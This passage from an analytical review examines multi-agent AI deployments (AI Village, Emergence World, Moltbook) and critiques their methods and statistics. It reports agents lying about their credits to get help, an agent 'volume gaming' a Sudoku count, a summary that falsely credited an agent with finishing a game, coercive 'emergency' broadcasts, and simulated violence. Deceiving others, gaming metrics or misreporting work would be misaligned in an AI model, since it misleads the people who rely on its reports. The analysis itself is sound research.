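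Other evidence makes it likely that the pairs did separate to some extent. sami mostly wrote essays and uro composed music, a difference that a content-based method should easily detect. In samiopenlife's *I built a space for other AIs to write in*, sami describes liv as interested in what comes after proving that one exists, and ne as quieter and more interested in the gap between stored and active memories. This is one agent's impression of a few posts, but liv and ne use the same model. The 13 copies of Eko also diverged, although they shared a model and prompt.

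Even a clear separation within the pairs would not show whether the differences come from the agents or from their files. OpenClaw puts an agent's own files into its context each time the agent wakes, so uro keeps reading about uro's projects. If the researchers gave uro's files to sami and sami started composing, the individuality would be in the files. Masumori and colleagues say that their score reflects an agent's concerns and activities, not a stable personality.

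The low score in chat is also ambiguous. Agents in one conversation usually discuss the same subject, and a content-based method will place their messages close together even if one is cheerful and another gloomy. To measure a shared way of writing, the researchers would need to compare the style of messages about the same subject.

### Studying a system while changing it

Masumori and colleagues treat the constant changes as part of their method, which they call constructive. They build a system that tries to survive, observe where it struggles to find out what it lacks, and then add that. In their view, how agents maintain themselves or reshape their surroundings can't be studied in a frozen system, because both require a system that is free to change. The charts mark the major changes, but the researchers say these marks indicate only when the changes happened, not that they caused anything.

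This is a good defence of claims that a single case can establish, such as that an agent can keep a website going for weeks, sell a book or fall for a suspicious email. These things might never have happened without the team's repairs and improvements. The method also revealed obstacles that a closed simulation would have hidden, such as agents having no way to obtain an identity or a wallet by themselves.

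It doesn't work as well for claims about causes. The late-April change had at least five parts, including the merged sessions, and each could be present or absent, which gives at least $2^5 = 32$ possible versions. The team observed two of them, one after the other, in agents that were also getting older, gaining new neighbours and filling their memories. The six agents read each other's messages, so they don't count as six independent tests. *Artificial Life in the Wild*, an ALIFE 2026 workshop on such deployments, lists reproducibility under changing conditions among its topics, so the problem goes beyond this project.

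The team could have included comparisons while the system evolved by changing uro's prompt two weeks before sami's and ne's two weeks before liv's. Each changed agent would then have had a partner with the same model and the old prompt. The partners would still have read messages from the agents with the new prompt, which might have made them more active too. With only two pairs, both changed agents would be more active than their partners by chance one time in four, so the team would have needed to repeat the comparison with new agents.

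## Agents in a group

The six OpenLife agents read each other's messages, but they also had money to manage and the internet to act on. In three other projects, agents mainly have each other to act on. The AI Village puts them in a group chat, Emergence World in a simulated town, and Moltbook on a discussion forum. People supplied goals or standing instructions in all three, despite the projects' reputation as places where agents run their own affairs. Only the Village sometimes suspended its goals.

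### Free weeks in the AI Village

The charity AI Digest has run the AI Village on weekdays since April 2025. It began with four agents running for two hours a day, and Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* later reported 27 agents running for eight hours a day. The agents use models from different companies, and each has its own Linux computer and email account. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that the program builds each prompt from a description of the situation and tools, the agent's memory, the latest chat messages and the agent's latest actions. AI Digest usually announces a new goal in the chat on Monday and puts a reminder of it in the system prompt.

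Some periods had no assigned goal. The table shows AI Digest's wording for four of these periods, from *Holiday* (2025), *Choose your own goal!* (2025), *Each agent* (2025) and *Pick your own goal* (2026).

| Period | No-task instruction | What else the message contained | What some agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | "Feel free to do whatever you would like to do." | Suggestions to prepare for future goals or reflect on the last one | Repaired their online shops, played a role-playing game |
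| October 2025 | "I'm not going to give you a goal" | No documents, spreadsheets or bug reports; state a goal every day | Generative art, an astronomy bot, an archive of research papers |
| December 2025 | "Each agent: choose your own goal and pursue it!" | Pick something entirely new; answer all email as a side-quest | Letters about philosophy, email systems, dashboards |
| February 2026 | "pick your own goal!" | Finish the park clean-up; don't "sleep, wait, or monitor" | A handbook, archive and timeline of the Village, essays |

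The July message was the only one that gave the agents time without a goal, and it included a promise of a new goal within days. In the other three periods, the assignment was to choose a goal, much like the task step in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*. Even so, AI Digest's staff had to tell the agents in October to stop waiting, and in February they told them beforehand not to wait. The steady activity in these weeks was therefore partly due to the organisers.

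The rest of each message also affected what the agents chose. In July they had just finished a contest to sell merchandise, and AI Digest told them that their shops would continue. After customers complained in the chat, the agents spent much of the two-day holiday fixing T-shirt listings that offered only one size. A viewer also suggested the role-playing game.

In December, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 took up the email side-quest and built elaborate systems for managing their contacts. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose to write to people about philosophy. Their choice fits the interest in consciousness that Claude models have shown in other scaffolds, but AI Digest had just pointed out that people were waiting for replies.

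The February message announced that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would retire after 293 days in the Village, longer than any other agent. The agents then produced a time capsule, a handbook of Village operations and a timeline of 487 events in the Village's history. Claude Opus 4.6 continued the park clean-up work by writing a toolkit for organising similar events.

October offers better evidence of what the models contributed, because AI Digest ruled out some activities but suggested no subject. o3 worked on a program to fetch NASA's astronomy picture of the day, and GPT-5 archived AI papers and checked every file. Sonnet 4.5 made images with code, including a flock of birds and a plant grown from simple rules. It also ran Conway's Game of Life, though only to test a way of pasting code into the editor. Ou's and Solomon's Claude agents had also built Life, but flocks, plants and Life are standard subjects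 for this kind of art. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a framework for AI governance and a history of the Village, despite the ban on documents.

These accounts need some caution because Claude models wrote the summaries on AI Digest's timeline. According to AI Digest's list of goals, Opus 4.1 finished a game of Mahjong Solitaire during a week of games in August 2025. But Binksmith looked more closely in *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* and found that the agent had never matched a pair of tiles. The summaries are probably more reliable on what the agents chose to do than on how well it went.

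### A week of games and the habits it left behind

The games week had a fixed goal, to complete as many games as possible, but the seven agents could choose which ones. GPT-5 picked Minesweeper after one minute and never switched. Claude Opus 4 settled on 2048, in which the player slides numbered tiles together, and Opus 4.1 ended up with Sudoku. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried more than 19 games and left most of them after mistaking its own misclicks for bugs. Two agents copied others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried four games before switching to 2048 like Opus 4, and Grok 4 briefly played Minesweeper like GPT-5.

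o3 hardly played at all. It spent almost the whole week looking for a spreadsheet called the "environment matrix", which it believed it had worked on during the preceding holiday. Binksmith gives two reasons, o3's general fondness for spreadsheets and the contents of its memory.

Every 40 actions, such as clicks or messages, the scaffold prompts an agent to write down what to remember. It then adds this note to the agent's memory and starts a fresh context. If the memory grows too long, the agent has to shorten it. AI Digest doesn't clear the memory between goals. o3 had added the new goal to its memory but left the old to-do items in place, so they appeared as unfinished work in every new context.

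AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* describes a free week that came directly after a week of assigned games. Opus 4 kept playing 2048, Opus 4.1 kept playing Sudoku, and o3 kept searching for a spreadsheet. When the administrators replied that the spreadsheet had never existed, o3 created a "reconstructed" version for the others to fill in from memory. Because AI Digest had assigned games the week before, the Opus models' choices don't show that they like number puzzles. The earlier goal didn't determine everything, since 3.7 Sonnet switched to writing a newsletter series.

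The agents' memories preserved activities better than facts. During the free week, Opus 4 celebrated its "FIRST EVER 128 TILE", although the week before it had made a 256 tile, which takes two 128 tiles. AI Digest had told Gemini 2.5 Pro to assume that problems with its computer were its own mistakes, and the agent did better while this instruction was at the top of its memory. The instruction similarly lost its meaning over many rewrites, and the agent went back to seeing bugs everywhere.

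Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro began the December free week by compiling an "Atlas of Friction", a catalogue of supposed faults. They dropped it as soon as AI Digest explained that most of the faults were their own errors. Reports of imaginary bugs also took over a debating contest in September 2025, so the habit doesn't depend on free time. Agents also write about the Village itself when they have an assigned goal. During the Village's first goal, a charity fundraiser, they tended to write coordination documents instead of raising money.

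A numerical target seems to change agents' behaviour more. According to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that agent wrote bestiaries, tarot decks and dozens of meditations in its free stretches, but turned down other agents' projects once it had to maximise its balance on a prediction market. On a worksheet it answered alone before meeting the other agents, it said it would spend a free day with no expectations writing a small program that invents islands with geological histories, and then get distracted reading. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.7* records a very similar answer from that model, with constellations instead of islands.

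The two answers suggest a shared Claude habit, though the worksheet's other questions, about favourite shoes and jokes, invited playful answers. These agents' actual output was much larger. Opus 4.6 built an online world with more than 44,000 chambers after AI Digest asked for worlds that kept expanding. Opus 4.7 claimed to have completed 32,700 Sudokus in one day and later called the total almost pure "volume gaming".

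AI Digest has made one informal comparison between scaffolds, by adding a second copy of Opus 4.5 that ran in a scaffold based on Claude Code. Binksmith reports that nobody noticed a major difference in competence over four months. He doesn't say whether the two copies chose similar projects. If they did, one reason could be that they were reading the same chat.

### How one agent's choice becomes another's prompt

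When an agent posts a message in the Village, the program puts it into the next prompt of every agent in the room. A model that reads "I'm building an archive, who wants to help?" receives a suggestion, much as it does when AI Digest announces a goal. If it agrees and saves the plan, the suggestion stays in its memory after the chat has moved on. When it posts progress reports, it suggests the archive to everyone again. Two copies of a model in conversation also influence each other this way, but in a group one message can redirect many agents at once.

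In February, one agent announced the time capsule as its "new personal goal". Another soon contributed more than 20 documents, and others built a website for it. Similarly, one agent had entered 55 events in the timeline, which grew to 487 as several agents researched different periods. Most of the agents who worked on these history projects had joined one that another agent proposed, so a count of finished work could overstate how many had their own interest in history.

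According to AI Digest's profiles, Opus 4.6 agreed to 79% of the 108 requests it received from other agents and carried out 75%. Other agents agreed to 97% of the 95 requests it made. Opus 4.7 agreed to 87% of the 74 requests it received. These figures cover weeks with and without assigned goals, so they don't show whether agents are easier to recruit in their free time.

Agents can also refuse to join another agent's plans. During a goal that began on 27 April 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 tried to connect the other agents' projects to its own system, and when they declined, it sent "emergency" broadcasts with countdowns. AI Digest's *Build your own interactive world!* (2026) describes how the other agents politely kept their projects separate.

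The same week shows that similar behaviour needn't come from imitation. AI Digest had asked each agent to build an online world without being influenced by the others. On the second day, AI Digest complained that most of the worlds looked like ordinary websites, and within hours all the agents had switched to spaces that visitors could explore. They may have borrowed ideas from one another, but they had all received the same complaint too. Their worlds then grew to absurd sizes in what looked like a competition, but the opening message had told them to "keep adding and expanding more and more".

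Copying also makes it hard to infer a model's preferences from one group. Suppose that a model working alone would choose to build an archive 10% of the time. In a group of ten, the first agent makes its own choice, and each of the others copies that choice with a probability of 60% or otherwise chooses for itself. If the first agent builds an archive, each of the others does so with a probability of

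$$0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.64$$

About seven of the ten agents will then build archives. If the first agent does something else, each of the others has only a 4% chance of building one, and usually none will. The model's own preference is 10% in both cases. An observer of a single group would greatly overestimate this preference or miss it.

Statisticians express this loss of information as an effective sample size. If $n$ agents have an average correlation of $\rho$ between their choices, they provide about as much information on the model's preference as

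$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent agents. In the example, $\rho$ is about 0.41, so ten agents are worth about two. Letting the group run for longer doesn't help, because the later choices build on the earlier ones. Researchers need more groups that start afresh, and the Village has only one continuous history.

### Emergence World's five towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) did start several groups from scratch. The researchers' company, Emergence AI, built a simulated town with more than 40 places, over 120 tools, live weather and news, and a town hall where agents can vote on new laws. Ten agents lived in each of five copies of the town for 15 days. In four copies, all ten agents used the same model, and in the fifth they used a mixture of models. The researchers say they ran each version "several times", but don't give the number, and they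 report one representative run of each.

| Model in the town | Agents alive at the end | Violence, as the researchers rated it | New constitutional articles | Public posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | None | 32 | 249 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | Extreme | 12 | 281 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | Extreme | 0 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | Low | 0 | 12 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 of 10 | Medium | 15 | 360 |

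Fortune (2026) reported that the Grok town had 183 crimes and went extinct within four days. The researchers also give four days, but their daily table lists new violations in the town on a sixth date.

These agents were given goals. The system prompt listed four needs, one of which was energy. It fell constantly and came with the warning "YOU WILL DIE if it reaches 0%". Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on the rewards. Another need, influence, rose when an agent got proposals accepted or published good blog posts. Each agent also had a profession with a "north star" to pursue. A section headed "BIAS TOWARD ACTION" included a warning that idle talk and passive observation used up energy. The constitution made voting a duty.

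Much of the agents' self-government and public writing was therefore a way to stay alive and follow instructions, rather than a sign of their preferences. The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of those votes were in favour. One of their first laws was an "Inaction Tax" proposed by an agent named Flora, whose role description had asked for taxes, redistribution and an economy that punishes inaction.

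The violence also reflected the prompts. The researchers provided tools for punching, theft and arson to create moral dilemmas. The tool descriptions identified these acts as crimes, but the prompt also listed punching among the ways to gain influence. In the Grok town, the agent Anchor returned a punch, saying "punch the complacency out!" Anchor's role description called complacency the enemy and recommended physical confrontations.

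In a blog post quoted by Fortune, the simulation's co-creators, including the company's chief executive, Satya Nitta, interpret their results as agents going beyond static rules and exploring their boundaries. But some of the roles had pushed the agents towards those boundaries from the start. The Claude agents had the same roles and tools and committed no crimes, so the model clearly affected how agents responded to those roles. The Claude agents did lie, and an audit of the credit records confirmed 18 cases in which one claimed to have no credits and asked for help while holding some. Agents in the town die without credits, so these lies don't show how the Claude agents would behave with nothing at stake.

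The prompts also differed slightly, because each named the agent's model. An agent told that Grok powers its brain might act according to what it has learned about Grok. Removing the name would be an easy ablation.

### Ten residents, one history

The survival figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because residents of the same town rob, feed and vote for one another, so their deaths are not independent. One early fight can start a chain of revenge that kills everyone in the town. The chance of all ten deaths falling in one town is about 1 in 92,000 only if the deaths are spread at random among the 20 agents in the Claude and Grok towns.

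The proper unit of analysis is the whole run. With three runs of each model, there is about a one in ten chance that all of either model's towns would survive and all of the other's would die out by chance alone. With five runs of each, the chance is about one in 126. Akkil and colleagues say that the general outcome was the same in every repetition. This is valuable evidence, but its strength depends on the number of repetitions, which they don't report. They make no statistical claims about which model is better, and they chose cheaper models rather than each company's best.

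The mixed town was meant to show whether agents behave differently in different company. Its best-known case is Kade, a Claude agent that committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town, after a Gemini agent burned down Kade's home and the library twice, Kade threatened the arsonist once and stole from it twice, its only violations in 4,122 actions. The researchers call this normative drift, a shift in an agent's conduct towards the norms of those around it.

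Kade's three acts don't establish a lasting shift. An agent that committed three violations per 4,122 actions would have a 26% chance of committing none in 1,826. The other nine Claude agents in the all-Claude town were just as law-abiding, which makes a real difference between the towns more likely. But Kade's acts were all part of one quarrel, and no one in the all-Claude town burned down houses. If someone had, Kade might have retaliated there too. Kade's behaviour depended on the other agents, but this may be because they provoked it rather than because it adopted a new norm.

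The Grok agents changed more, with violations falling from 4.6% of their actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. The researchers suggest that peaceful neighbours restrained them. But Grok played only three of the ten roles in the mixed town, and Anchor's was not among them. The 4.6% is an average over all ten roles, so part of the drop could come from the difference in roles. It would help to compare the same three roles in both towns and to rerun the mixed town with the models assigned to different roles.

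### Scheduled posts on Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents, modelled on Reddit, that opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in topical communities called submolts. Early posts that discussed consciousness or a lobster-themed religion, or complained about humans, attracted wide attention. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the site as having no human users in the loop, and *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) calls posting there a discretionary activity alongside the agents' main jobs.

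*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) analyzed 228,684 posts from the site's first 17 days and concluded that the agents are "not fully autonomous". Their owners write the files that set their character, posting rules and actions at each heartbeat. A person can also bypass the site's test for agents and post directly through a program. Two spam campaigns posted this way on a large scale, with a peak of about 5,000 posts in one minute, a number that would have taken about nine hours at the average rate for the period. Counting posts is therefore a poor way to measure what agents in general like to discuss.

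*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tries to use the timing of posts to distinguish what agents do on their own from what their owners prompt. Many agents run on OpenClaw and wake at regular intervals of four hours or more to read the site and decide whether to post. A post that breaks this rhythm suggests that a person prompted it. According to 10a Labs, Li estimates that people may have influenced a majority of the active accounts, and concludes that human direction explains the themes of consciousness, religion and hostility toward humans.

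A regular posting rhythm can show that nobody typed an instruction just before a post, but it is limited evidence of autonomy because the timer itself delivers an instruction that someone wrote earlier. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week. A timer sent some of them the message "Check your Moltbook heartbeat and engage per your SOUL.md personality." Each agent had about 400 sessions, or one every 25 minutes. Li's timing method would count posts from these sessions as autonomous if it detected the schedule, even though every session began with a request to take part.

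Wilson and colleagues also come closest to an ablation on Moltbook. They varied the disposition file, the model and the file of operating rules one at a time. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model, the average length of posts and comments ranged from 9 to 261 words across five disposition files, including the default. With the default file, it ranged from 92 to 216 words across five models. The researchers conclude that the disposition file is the dominant influence.

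That conclusion depends heavily on an agent named Oracle, whose file told it to speak rarely. With Oracle included, the longest average is 28 times the shortest. Without it, the ratio is 3.1, not far from the 2.3 for the models. The researchers also designed the characters to be as different as possible, but had to take the models as they were. Each condition had only one agent, and the timer's message to the agents with other models omitted the reference to SOUL.md. The experiment shows that an owner can largely determine how an agent writes, but not whether the file or the model generally has more influence.

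### What the forum rewards

The site adds further prompts. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) describes how communities, moderators and votes on Moltbook determine which posts agents see and what signs of approval come with them. If an agent's post about its memory gets many votes, more agents read it when they next wake. Some reply or write similar posts, so later visitors see more on the same subject. A subject can spread this way from one early post even if few agents would have chosen it on an empty forum.

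10a Labs found that posts on philosophy and identity drew more comments on average than technical ones, and suggested that agents may naturally gravitate towards such subjects. Visibility could explain some of this, because an agent can only comment on posts the site shows it. Among posts with more than 50 comments, the largest group was about keeping memories between sessions, and smaller groups were about heartbeats and working while humans sleep. These all describe how OpenClaw agents run. sami also used OpenClaw, and sami's early writing on the open internet covered the same subjects.

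The agents may also influence one another less than the volume of posts suggests. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that the site is mostly "a thin simulacrum" of human forums, where agents imitate templates instead of having sustained exchanges. If so, many agents could write alike because they share a model, a default file and a posting format, rather than because they copied each other.

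An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could wake identical agents on the same schedule and show some of them the real forum, some an empty one, and some a forum where all the popular posts are about an unusual subject, such as gardening. If the agents on the empty forum still wrote about memory and identity, they would not have picked up those subjects from other agents. If those on the third forum wrote about gardening, it would show how much popular posts can influence what agents write about. Each agent would need its own copy of the forum, because otherwise the first one to post would change what the others read.
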